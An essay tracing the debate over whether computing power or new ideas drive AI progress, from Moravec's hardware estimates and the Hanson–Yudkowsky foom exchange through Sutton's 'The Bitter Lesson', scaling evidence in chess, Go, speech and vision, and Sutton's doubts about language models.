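# The bitter lesson and scaling results as evidence that computing power sets the pace of AI progress

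## The dispute over hardware and ideas before 2019

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed for about half a century over what limits its progress. Some hold the compute-paced view, that growth in available computing power mainly determines how fast AI improves. Others hold the insight-limited view, that the pace depends mainly on discovering better ideas and hardware is seldom the obstacle. Forecasters care about the answer because the price of computing power has followed a fairly regular curve for decades, while nobody has a comparable curve for ideas. The answer also matters for predicting how abruptly very capable AI would arrive.

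An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer can follow. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units, with an adjustable number setting the strength of each connection. Training means feeding the network examples and adjusting these numbers slightly after each batch so that its output improves. Programmers write the training procedure but don't choose the final numbers themselves. Compute is the computing work that people spend on training, running or experimenting with an AI system. Researchers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. A machine that does a trillion operations per second performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in a day. An insight, here, is a new idea about how to build or train a system that improves results with the same amount of compute. Moore's law is the chip engineer Gordon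 Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though many writers use the name more loosely for the steady exponential fall in the price of computing.

### Moravec's hardware argument

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) made an early case for hardware by estimating how far the computers of the day fell short of a brain. He estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations per second, each to a full image of a million points. A PDP-10, the usual machine in AI laboratories at the time, needed about 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. A separate estimate, based on the number of neurons in the brain and how often they can switch, also gave a factor of about a million.

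The cost of an electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years. He expected it to fall a hundredfold over the next five years, as microprocessors went into consumer goods, and then tenfold over the five years after that. On that schedule, a million dollars would buy human-equivalent computing power in about ten years.

Moravec used an analogy with flight to explain why more computing power should bring intelligence. A designer with a weak engine has to find a nearly perfect wing, but with a strong enough engine even a shingle will fly, and the designer can then improve the wing through flight tests. He thought AI researchers with weak computers were likewise spending their effort on clever shortcuts that might not exist. With more power, they could test competing schemes against each other, see which worked, and learn from the results. The essay therefore already contained two separate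 ideas, that power makes known methods work and that it helps researchers find new ones.

John McCarthy, a founder of the field, was unconvinced. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a memo under his initials in the archive of the Stanford AI laboratory, he saw no guarantee that current ideas would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. He thought existing computers could reach human level if programmed well enough. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase in power.

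McCarthy also proposed a test of Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. By Moravec's own figures, the laboratory's newer computer could process one large image completely in 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. McCarthy argued that if a brute-force method for vision existed, Moravec ought to be able to demonstrate it by leaving the machine on overnight. The test is fair for a finished program processing one image, because running it slowly doesn't change the answer. It is much less fair for anything that depends on trial and error or on learning from many examples, because a day's worth of experiments would take about 2,700 years if slowed down a millionfold.

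By 1998 Moravec was at Carnegie Mellon University and had two more decades of results to draw on. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he claimed that AI programs improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. He measured speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and gave examples from computer vision. One MIPS is enough to track a white line, 100 to follow a road, and 10,000 to pick out solid objects in a cluttered scene. To estimate how much power would match the human brain, he compared the retina with robot vision programs. The retina appears to detect edges and motion at a million points ten times a second, and each detection takes a program about 100 instructions, so matching a retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS. He predicted that machines this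 powerful would become cheap enough to be worth using in the 2020s.

An obvious objection to the view that hardware sets the pace of AI was that computers had become far more powerful since 1960 while AI had advanced little. Moravec replied that AI programs had not received the extra power. Computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. The field began with some of the largest machines in the world, then lost funding, and later spread its money over more groups with cheaper machines. After 1990 the power available to individual programs doubled yearly, reaching about 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs that read text, recognised speech and steered cars began to work. Moravec used chess as a control case because computer companies had consistently lent chess programmers their best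 hardware for the publicity. Chess programs improved steadily over the same period, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec credited this improvement to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, careful tuning, and above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore.

Moravec also noticed that the best programs relied more on learning as computers became faster. Programmers hand-crafted the best programs at 1 MIPS, but those at 100 MIPS had so many parameters that learning procedures set them better than people could. Text readers, for example, went from hand-built detectors for parts of letters to programs that learned whole typefaces from examples. He expected large computers at the factory to do the learning and much smaller ones in each robot to use the result, which separates the computing power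 needed to train a system from that needed to run it.

The figure of 100 million MIPS is uncertain. The PDP-10 ran at just under 1 MIPS, so the target rose from a million PDP-10s in 1976 to more than a hundred million in 1998. Anders Sandberg, commenting on the paper, counted signals between groups of neurons instead and got a figure a hundred times higher still. But if computing power doubles every year, as Moravec thought it was doing in the late 1990s, a hundredfold error moves the predicted date by less than seven years. The weak point of the argument is its inference from hardware to ability.

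Robin Hanson, who later became Yudkowsky's opponent, challenged that step in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because these fields looked limited by processor speed. They had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program had been told about the world, and Hanson saw no particular reason for progress on those problems to follow hardware. Moravec's success stories might therefore reflect which fields he had picked. Moravec answered that the researchers had chosen the wrong problems. He thought that most human competence is unconscious and needs both enormous processing power and enormous stores of accumulated knowledge. In the essay *Ripples and Puddles*, he granted that the opposing view, that the hardware is sufficient but concepts are missing, can seem plausible for reasoning,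 but he called it preposterous for sight and hearing.

Hanson also asked why, if the speed of each researcher's computer sets the pace, one shouldn't dismiss most of the researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but held that "under current circumstances, I think computer power is the pacing factor for AI". He then worked out a small model in which a researcher's machine has 100 MIPS in the first year, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. The gap is a factor of a million, or about 2²⁰, so it closes in twenty years. Giving each researcher *k* times as much computing saves log₂ *k* years. If seven-eighths of a thousand researchers are dismissed and the other 125 get eight times the computing, the hardware is ready in year 17. If only ten remain, each with a supercomputer,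 it is ready in year 14.

Moravec wrote that the ten researchers could not get through enough trial and error in the time, because many contributions depend on luck "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". His argument made the number of researchers an input again, alongside computing power. Hanson saw that the model lacked a production function, the economist's term for a formula that relates inputs to output. It would give the rate of successful trials for any combination of researchers and computing power. Without one, the model gives the date at which the hardware will be ready but not whether anyone will have found the methods by then. Neither man had the data to estimate that function.

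### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Ten years later Hanson was an economist at George Mason University, and in late 2008 he argued at length on the blog Overcoming Bias with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a live debate from 2011 and later essays. Their main subject was "foom", the possibility that one AI system would improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind within weeks or hours. Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded system would jump without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%.

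Computing power was a side issue in this argument, but an important one. If better algorithms are most of what separates weak AI from strong AI, a program could become strong by rewriting itself on a single machine. But if the difference is mostly compute, the program first has to buy, rent or steal hardware, which is slower and more likely to be noticed.

Yudkowsky had once made forecasts as Moravec did, using Moore's law and an estimate of human-equivalent hardware. He gave them up when he concluded that such estimates apply only to someone who copies the brain's algorithms. With a different design on different hardware, he reasoned, the amount of computing needed depends on how clever the designer is, and a better designer could need far less than the brain-based estimate.

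Yudkowsky drew his favourite evidence from biology. Human brains are about three times the size expected for a primate of human body weight, he wrote, and the prefrontal cortex about six times, yet humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees. He concluded that this gap plainly did not require a hundredfold increase in computing power, and that most of it comes from the brain's algorithms. The comparison is strong within its limits, but it concerns the computing power needed to run a finished brain. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years and an immense number of animals to find the design. Yudkowsky was aware of this and replied that evolution searches very poorly, because it tries small random changes near the current design. People have insights, which he defined as pieces of knowledge that greatly reduce the work of solving a wide range of problems, as calculus did for physics. He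 argued that a search with enough insight needs only a fraction of the trials.

Yudkowsky added recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the methods used to build AI, so that each improvement helps with the next. In the simplest model, a constant outside effort produces linear growth, *y* = *mt*, where *y* is ability, *t* is time and *m* is a constant. If the rate of growth is instead proportional to the ability already reached, the equation becomes *dy*/*dt* = *my*, whose solution is the exponential *y* = *e*^(*mt*). Yudkowsky did not think anyone could predict a real AI from such equations, but he used them to show why past trends might fail once the results of research improve the researcher. He expected such a process either to stall almost at once or to accelerate explosively, because steady growth at a human pace would require returns to diminish at just the right rate.

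*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review that searched the debate for testable predictions, gathers what Yudkowsky wrote about compute. He expected "returns on algorithms to dominate" during an intelligence explosion, and AI in general to be mostly a matter of algorithms. He guessed that an ordinary desktop computer of 2008 could run a mind of roughly human ability. He wrote that he could not rule out a project that ran on huge amounts of hardware from the start, but he found that case harder to analyse because it was not the one he expected.

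Hanson doubted that a few large insights would be enough to turn the AI of 2008 into human-level AI. He cited Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools, which is about as close to recursive improvement as a human group has come. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought that even a demonstration of modern software would not have helped Engelbart much, since useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. In a 2010 post, he compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got many details right, and said no grand theory could redesign them from scratch.

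In 2008 Hanson thought capable AI would come from knowledge. He admired Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat and his colleagues entered common-sense facts into a database by hand, in a logical notation. Lenat had earlier built Eurisko, a program that modified its own rules for solving problems, and Yudkowsky thought it was possibly the most sophisticated self-improving AI up to that time. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that AI programs learn slowly because they know so little, so people would have to supply facts until the system knew enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson found this reasonable and concluded that "architecture is overrated".

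Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He suggested testing a program by replacing every English word in it with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. He argued that Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before, but Cyc would be left with some counting and a little logic, because its other terms had meaning only to the people who read them. Hanson objected that a person whose words were all scrambled this way could not hold a conversation either.

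By the live debate in 2011, Hanson had moved somewhat closer to the view that hardware drives AI progress. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as saying that AI successes come when hardware costs fall enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", and that new architecture deserved only a little of the credit for recent results. His examples were Watson, the IBM system that won a television quiz that year, and Google researcher Peter Norvig's argument that large amounts of data beat elegant theories. He now conceded that Cyc still did not learn fast, and that Lenat might have gathered too little content or the wrong kind. He thought future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to vast mental content and vast computing resources.

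That last formula combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. The hardware claim is that old methods succeed once computing is cheap enough, and the content claim is that what a system knows matters more than its design. In 2008 Hanson had tied the content claim to a particular way of supplying the knowledge, which was typing it in. If a learning method from the 1980s, run on far larger machines, picked up broad knowledge from ordinary text with no facts entered by hand, Hanson would be right about hardware and wrong about Cyc. Knowledge would still be important, but in a form that Lenat had not planned for. If a small group with ordinary computers wrote a program that learned as well as a person does, Hanson would be wrong about hardware, whether or not the content claim was true. The later review favored Hanson on compute and Yudkowsky on Cyc.

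### Hardware-limited and software-limited arrival

Between the blog posts and the live debate, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined the hardware argument premise by premise in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. The first premise is that processing power beyond that of the human brain will be cheap within a few decades. The second is that if it were, the software for human-level AI would probably follow within two decades. The conclusion is that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. The "singularity" in the title is the burst of change that many people expect to follow human-level AI.

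Critics mostly attack the second premise, and Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, reported mixed evidence on it. Better hardware had clearly helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, and had let researchers use larger datasets. But software improvements often seemed to bring larger jumps. Since 1970, computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not risen nearly as much. Sandberg suggested that research might have a serial bottleneck, because experiments take time and researchers need the results of one before they can design the next. Ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot do what a thousand people do in ten.

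The two authors were mainly interested in the implications for how AI would arrive. Suppose first that hardware is the limit. Researchers then know roughly what to build and are waiting for machines large enough to run it. The first human-level system will use about all the computing power its makers can afford, leaving little for additional copies. Growth from then on can be no faster than growth in the supply of hardware.

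If software is the limit, computers pass the level needed to run a human-level mind and keep improving for years while researchers lack the algorithm. By the time someone finds it, hardware far exceeds the requirement, a surplus that Shulman and Sandberg called a hardware overhang. If the algorithm comes twenty years after the hardware was sufficient, and computing power doubles every two years, the surplus is 2¹⁰, or about a thousandfold. Within days of the discovery, the money that would have run one system twenty years earlier could run a thousand copies, or one system a thousand times faster. A pessimist about software should therefore expect AI to come late and abruptly, while an optimist should expect it early, with a takeoff that at first goes no faster than Moore's law. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for an arrival that is both late and gradual.

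He worried more about the late case. After decades of disappointment, few institutions would have prepared for a sudden success, and whoever succeeded first would have strong reasons to skimp on safety.

The argument treats the computing power needed for AI as a single quantity, the power to run it. Moravec's split between factory and robot suggests counting the power to train it separately. If training a system takes thousands of times as much computing as running it, the machines that trained it can run a large number of copies as soon as training ends. Some overhang would then exist even if hardware had been the limit all along. A long wait for software would still add to the surplus, so late arrival would still differ from early arrival, but early arrival would be less gentle than Sandberg described.

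### Three meanings of "compute drives progress"

The people in this dispute often argued past each other, because the statement that compute drives progress can mean at least three things:

1. More compute was necessary. AI could not have reached a given level of ability without it.
2. More compute was sufficient, given methods already known. Researchers could have reached that level by running those methods on larger machines.
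3. Compute growth sets the rate of progress, including the rate at which researchers find new methods.

None of these claims implies another. For example, (2) holds but (1) fails if scaling up an old method is enough to reach some ability that a cleverer method would have reached on a small machine. McCarthy's memo comes close to denying both. He thought existing computers might be enough if well programmed, and that a billion times the power might not be enough with existing ideas. Yudkowsky rejected the necessity of large compute most firmly. Moravec's phrase "pacing factor" commits him to some form of (3), but his remark about lottery tickets shows that he did not think compute alone set the pace.

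A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* proposed a thought experiment that helps in assessing the claims about necessity and sufficiency. It compares sending modern AI chips back to 2008 without instructions to sending back only the research papers, including the one that introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. The commenter bet that the papers would have done more.

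Anyone with a computer can run the part of the experiment that tests necessity, by restricting the best current methods to the compute of an earlier period. If the methods still match large systems, (1) is false. If they fall far short, that supports (1) for the methods now known, though never conclusively, because someone may yet find a better method for small machines. Yudkowsky's desktop estimate assumed that someone could.

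To test sufficiency, researchers should hold the method fixed and raise only the compute, adding whatever data the larger run needs. Steady gains on tasks that people care about would support (2). Gains that level off would count against it, as would abilities that appear only after the method changes, however much compute the old one receives. The word "known" must be applied carefully, because a large run usually includes dozens of small fixes that nobody had when the method was new. If researchers count those fixes as part of "the same method", they can overlook many insights.

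The claim about rate is the hardest to test. A correlation between AI performance and compute does not establish it, because money and the number of researchers have usually risen at the same time. Better evidence would come from cases where compute changed and the number of researchers did not, or the reverse. Claim (3) would gain support if laboratories that obtained more computing for experiments found better methods sooner than equally talented laboratories without it. It would also gain support if ideas went untested until machines could run them, as Moravec believed had happened between 1960 and 1990. Evidence against it would include important methods that researchers developed on small machines, or long periods when compute was plentiful and new methods did not appear. Sandberg's comparison of the billionfold growth in hardware with the modest growth in machine intelligence looks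 like evidence of such a period. Moravec would have answered that very little of that hardware growth reached AI programs.

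## The argument of "The Bitter Lesson" and its case histories

Moravec had based his case for hardware on estimates of the brain, while Richard Sutton's two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argued from the record of AI research. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the essay perhaps the most influential in the history of AI.

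Sutton's thesis is that general methods beat methods that rely on human expertise, "by a large margin". A general method works across many problems without built-in expert knowledge and improves when it gets more compute. His two examples are search, which means trying out many possibilities and comparing the results, and learning, which means adjusting a program from examples or experience. The argument runs as follows:

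1. The price of a unit of compute falls exponentially and will go on falling.
2. Researchers nevertheless work as if compute were constant, because a typical project ends before the growth makes much difference.
3. With compute constant, building in what experts know is one of the few ways to improve a program. It helps at first and pleases the researcher, but the gains level off and the additions can even hold up later progress.
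4. Search and learning keep improving for as long as compute grows.
5. In the long run, therefore, general methods win.

Suppose a general method needs thirty times as much compute to do as well as one that uses expert knowledge. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, it rises less than threefold during a three-year project but takes about ten years to rise thirtyfold.

But the expert-built program can run on the new hardware too. If its knowledge still gives it a thirtyfold advantage there, the general method never catches up. So falling prices alone don't establish Sutton's conclusion. The advantage from built-in knowledge must also shrink as compute grows, and Sutton gave reasons why it would. Expert knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it less suited to search and learning. Researchers who spend time on one approach have less for the other, and they become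 attached to the one they chose. Sutton allowed that the two approaches need not conflict and claimed only that they tend to in practice. He supported this historical claim with four cases.

### Chess and Go

A chess program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and judges the positions it reaches. In an example from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), each player has ten possible moves at each turn, so a program would have to judge 10,000 positions to see four moves ahead and a million to see six. Most computer chess researchers tried to use an understanding of the game to avoid this growth.

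Deep Blue instead relied on massive search. The basic plan was old. Claude Shannon had published on how to program a computer for chess in 1950, and soon afterwards Alan Turing wrote a procedure that he had to carry out by hand, at 15 to 30 minutes a move. In 1997 Deep Blue had 480 special-purpose processors and examined about 200 million positions a second. Sutton recalled that the researchers who had favoured human knowledge were "not good losers" and complained that brute force was neither a general strategy nor how people played.

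However, Deep Blue also contained a great deal of expert knowledge. Michael Nielsen, in rough notes on Sutton's essay, pointed out that it judged positions by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from deep knowledge of chess. For example, a rook behind a pawn that might be able to capture an enemy pawn got about half the credit it would have had on an open file. Deep Blue's builders thought this feature was critically important in the second game against Kasparov. The team had found many such features by having experts analyse games that earlier versions lost. Nielsen reasonably called the system a hybrid. It beat programs that had more knowledge and less search, but it did not do so by search alone.

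AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in 2017, is a much clearer example. It started with only the rules, played against itself, and learned its own way of judging positions in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Nielsen guessed that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, though he said he had no evidence for this. If he is right, the people who put chess knowledge into Deep Blue made the correct choice for the machines they had.

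Go is much harder to search than chess. After each player has moved once, chess allows 400 positions and Go about 130,000. Early Go researchers put enormous effort into using human knowledge and special features of the game to reduce the search their programs needed. Sutton judged that all these efforts proved "irrelevant, or worse" once programs searched effectively at scale.

Effective search required a new idea, Monte Carlo tree search, which programmers introduced in 2006. It estimates the value of a move by playing many quick games to the end, then concentrates on the moves that turn out best. A program using it soon reached the level of an advanced amateur on a small board. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this kind of search with neural networks and defeated the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Thompson and colleagues estimate very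 roughly that AlphaGo used 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue.

Sutton also credited self-play, through which a program learns a value function, which predicts how well the game is going. In the interview with Patel, he described AlphaGo as essentially a larger version of TD-Gammon, an earlier backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro that had played at the level of the world's best. TD-Gammon used temporal-difference learning, a technique Sutton helped to invent. The program corrects each prediction towards the one it makes a move later, instead of waiting for the result of the game. Sutton added that AlphaGo also searched in a new way and learned from final results, while AlphaZero went back to temporal differences. The victory in Go therefore came from an old way of learning, a newer way of searching, and far more compute than either had received before.

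### Speech and vision

The third case begins in the 1970s, when DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, sponsored a competition for speech recognition programs. Many entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which did much more computation. Such a model treats speech as a chain of hidden states, roughly the sounds the speaker intends, each of which produces various measurable sounds with certain probabilities. The program estimates these probabilities from recordings, then searches for the words most likely to have produced the speech it is given. Sutton wrote that the statistical methods won, and that over decades statistics and computation came to dominate all of natural language processing.

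The winners still needed a model, a procedure for fitting it, and recordings to fit it to. They too reached a plateau. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) reports two studies of broadcast news in which the error rate fell by the same amount each time the training data grew by the same factor. The speech researcher Roger K. Moore extrapolated from such results that perfect transcription would take between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings. By 2012 he thought error rates for ordinary conversation were approaching a floor of 20–50%. Grace also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who saw similar diminishing returns across language processing and vision, even for groups with large amounts of data and the best statistical techniques.

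Sutton attributes the next large improvement to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. So in speech recognition, one general method levelled off and another replaced it. Sutton could answer that deep learning relies even less on human knowledge than the earlier statistical method did, so the change still went in the direction he described. But more compute for the old method would apparently not have been enough.

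In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs that looked for edges or for simple solid shapes called generalized cylinders. Later they used SIFT, a hand-designed method for describing small patches of an image so that a program can recognise them again at a different size or angle. Sutton wrote that the field has discarded all of this for neural networks that build in only convolution and a few kinds of invariance. A convolutional network learns small detectors and applies the same ones at every position in the image, so it can recognise a cat in the corner without learning about corners separately.

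The turning point came in October 2012 at the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network later called AlexNet. Yann LeCun, who had developed such networks in the late 1980s, wrote in an email quoted by Grace that the Toronto team had an error rate of about 15% when everyone else was at 25%, and that the result stunned the whole field. He called the method "my good old convolutional net trained with backprop (and a few tricks)". Backprop, or backpropagation, is the standard way to calculate how much each connection in a network contributed to an error. LeCun credited the success to an extremely efficient program for running the network on GPUs, graphics chips developed for video games.

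On LeCun's account, AlexNet is close to an ideal case for Moravec, because the method was more than twenty years old and had lacked a machine that could run it. But data and newer techniques also mattered. The network had about 60 million adjustable numbers, and the contest supplied about 1.2 million hand-labelled photographs. With only a few thousand photographs, a network of that size could have memorised them and learned little about new ones, however fast the chips. The team also used units with a simpler response, which made training faster, and dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely on any single one. Because the entry combined compute, data and several recent ideas, the contest result doesn't show how much each contributed.

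### How large the margin was

Sutton gave no figure for the "large margin" between general methods and methods that rely on expert knowledge, and nobody seems to have measured it across a whole field. Researchers have instead measured how much progress came from hardware and how much from better software of every kind. Those measurements are relevant to the essay's stronger claim that, in the long run, "the only thing that matters" is making use of computation.

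Katja Grace compared the gains from hardware with those from better algorithms for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. For games she used Elo ratings, a scale on which a player 200 points ahead of an opponent should score about 76%. Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year for four decades. Her estimates of hardware's share of that gain were very noisy but consistent with about half. For Go she again estimated about half. Across the areas she studied, Grace estimated that the gains from better algorithms were 50–100% as large as those from hardware.

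Thompson and colleagues collected records in five fields and asked how closely performance followed computing power.

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation that compute explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18–22 | about ⅓ °F less error | 73–94% |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
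| Oil drilling (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

In all five fields, performance rose by roughly equal steps each time compute was multiplied by ten. Steady progress therefore required exponential growth in compute, which is the kind of growth Sutton's first premise describes. The evidence is uneven, though, because only five protein programs had usable figures and the oil result comes from one company. The researchers had dropped three other companies because their data were sparse or doubtful.

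For chess, the 88% figure differs from Grace's half because the two measure different things. If faster machines and better programs each added a steady 20 points a year to chess ratings, a graph of ratings against compute would be a straight line, and compute would "explain" 100% of the variation although it had produced only half of the gain. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by pointing to experiments within each field, such as weather forecasters giving the same forecast more computing time to see if it gets better. These experiments show that compute helps, but not how much of the overall gain came from compute and how much from the programs that improved alongside it.

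For chess, tests that hold the program fixed allow a rough estimate of hardware's share of the gains. In most of the figures Grace collected, doubling the hardware adds 30–60 points, or 100–200 points for a tenfold increase. Thompson and colleagues found that the compute used by chess programs grew by 38% a year, while the programs gained 38 points a year. At that rate of compute growth, hardware alone would have added about 14–28 points a year, or 37–75% of the gain. Weaker programs gained more from extra speed than strong ones do, so the upper part of the range is more likely for the whole period since 1957.

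Outside AI, the best-known figures favour algorithms much more heavily. They come from *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, in a passage that brianpeiris quotes in *Algorithms Rule Performance*. Martin Grötschel, an expert in optimisation, had observed that one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes the council's conclusion from such examples that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from processors.

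Grace thought this example was very likely chosen because its speedup was so large. Thompson and Sherry (2022), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, similarly complained that bold claims about algorithms have often rested on poor data or narrow problems. The example still shows that gains from software can far exceed gains from hardware on a problem people care about. It is weaker evidence about Sutton's ranking, because an algorithm for planning problems can also be general, and this one did not have to be given an experienced factory manager's way of thinking.

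### Human ingenuity in other places

Six days after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied with *A Better Lesson*. His main objection was that deep learning still relies on human ingenuity, but at a different stage, where it goes uncounted. People designed the convolutional network to recognise an object anywhere in the picture, and making a network learn this from scratch would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the architecture for each problem, decide how to train the network, and label the examples.

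Brooks gave the example of a stop sign with pieces of tape on it, which a network for self-driving cars classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person wouldn't make this mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. But the colour of a pixel depends on the lighting as well as the object, and the network had not learned to allow for that from tens of millions of images. Brooks thought that collecting and labelling better images would build in knowledge just as much as writing a colour correction stage would.

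Sutton himself had said that modern networks keep convolution and invariance, so both sides accept part of this. Building in the assumption that objects can appear anywhere is one choice that helps with almost every picture, whereas Deep Blue's programmers had to write thousands of features that were useless outside chess. A commenter on Brooks's reply suggested encoding knowledge that rules out wrong answers without ruling out right ones, and expected the best systems always to combine such knowledge with brute force.

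Brooks's point about the people who find these arrangements is stronger. Sutton came close to agreeing with it in 2025, when he told Patel that nothing in the usual training procedure makes a network generalise well, meaning that what it learns in one situation carries over properly to others. He said that when networks do generalise well, it is because researchers tried different designs until they found one that worked. If so, much of the apparent effect of compute depends on a long human search for designs that can use it.

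Brooks also disputed the premise that computation will keep getting cheaper. He wrote that some computer architects were seeing the doubling time for computation on a single chip go from one year to twenty. Nielsen agreed that Moore's law was fading but guessed that specialised chips and stacking circuits in three dimensions might still bring a millionfold improvement over the next few decades. He also expected organisations to spend far more on training. In the fields that Thompson and colleagues studied, higher spending had already made compute grow faster than hardware improved. Total compute can therefore keep rising for a while after the price stops falling, but each further step then costs several times as much as the one before.

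### The choice of cases

Sutton chose his four cases after he knew how they had turned out. Hanson had made much the same complaint about Moravec's examples twenty years earlier. Nielsen observed that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators. He also thought human understanding had brought far more progress than Moore's law in factoring large whole numbers. Grace, however, found that the computing time behind record factorisations had grown about ten-thousand-fold in two decades, and she couldn't tell how much of the progress came from hardware.

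Nielsen rejected the reply that calculators aren't AI, because it comes close to defining AI as whatever problems human understanding fails to solve, which would make the lesson true by definition. Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher whom Nielsen quotes, made a more useful distinction. In protein folding and some branches of physics, progress has come from combining machine learning with exact knowledge, such as the symmetries that physical laws obey. He thought Sutton's lesson applies more where knowledge of the field is weak or hard to express in mathematics. All four of Sutton's cases fit this description, since people can recognise a face or a good Go position without being able to say how.

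An encyclopaedia entry, *Bitter lesson*, cites a more systematic check. The analysis covered twenty years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and found strong adherence to the essay's principles. This is better evidence than a handful of famous victories, but Sutton had already used vision as an example, and conference papers partly reflect what was in fashion. A fair test would also need to include general methods that received plenty of compute and still failed, and Sutton doesn't mention any.

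Nielsen also complained that "ultimately", a word in Sutton's main claim, could mean five years or a hundred. Without a date, the claim is hard to refute and gives little guidance to someone choosing a method now. Sutton would presumably reply that researchers have usually underestimated how much compute they would soon have.

### Sutton's doubts about language models

Many people cite the essay to justify building larger language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Sutton was doubtful when Patel raised the subject in September 2025. He agreed that language models use massive computation and improve with more of it, up to the limits of the text on the internet. But he said they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, and he thought this would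 be another instance of the bitter lesson.

His reason was that such a model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world if it acts. It has no goal outside the text, so in ordinary use it can't find out whether it was right, and it doesn't keep learning from what happens next. Patel objected that predicting the next piece of text and then correcting the error is already a form of learning from surprise. He also pointed out that models trained further with reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, closer to planning, because one can compute the consequences of assumptions but has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world.

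Patel mainly argued that human text might be a good starting point, with learning from experience added on top. Sutton answered that one could have started from human knowledge in every earlier case, but that in practice this had always turned out badly because people became locked into that approach. The record in Go is more mixed. AlphaGo learned first from the games of human experts and beat the world's best players, and AlphaZero later became stronger still without using human games. In a follow-up, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel again argued that learning by imitation complements reinforcement learning. He expected language models to reach human-level general intelligence first and then to build successors along the lines Sutton proposed.

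The disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the essay. Sutton asked for methods that improve with compute, and also for systems that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". In chess and Go, the same program could satisfy both demands. Language models clearly satisfy the first, but it is less clear whether they satisfy the second. Nobody selects the facts for them or writes the rules, yet they learn almost entirely from what people have already discovered and written down.

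Sutton was pleased that search and learning had "totally won". AI researchers once called these "weak methods" because they used no special knowledge. But when Patel asked whether the lesson would still hold once AI systems did the research, Sutton called it an empirical observation about one seventy-year period, which need not apply to the next seventy years.

### What the cases say about compute and progress

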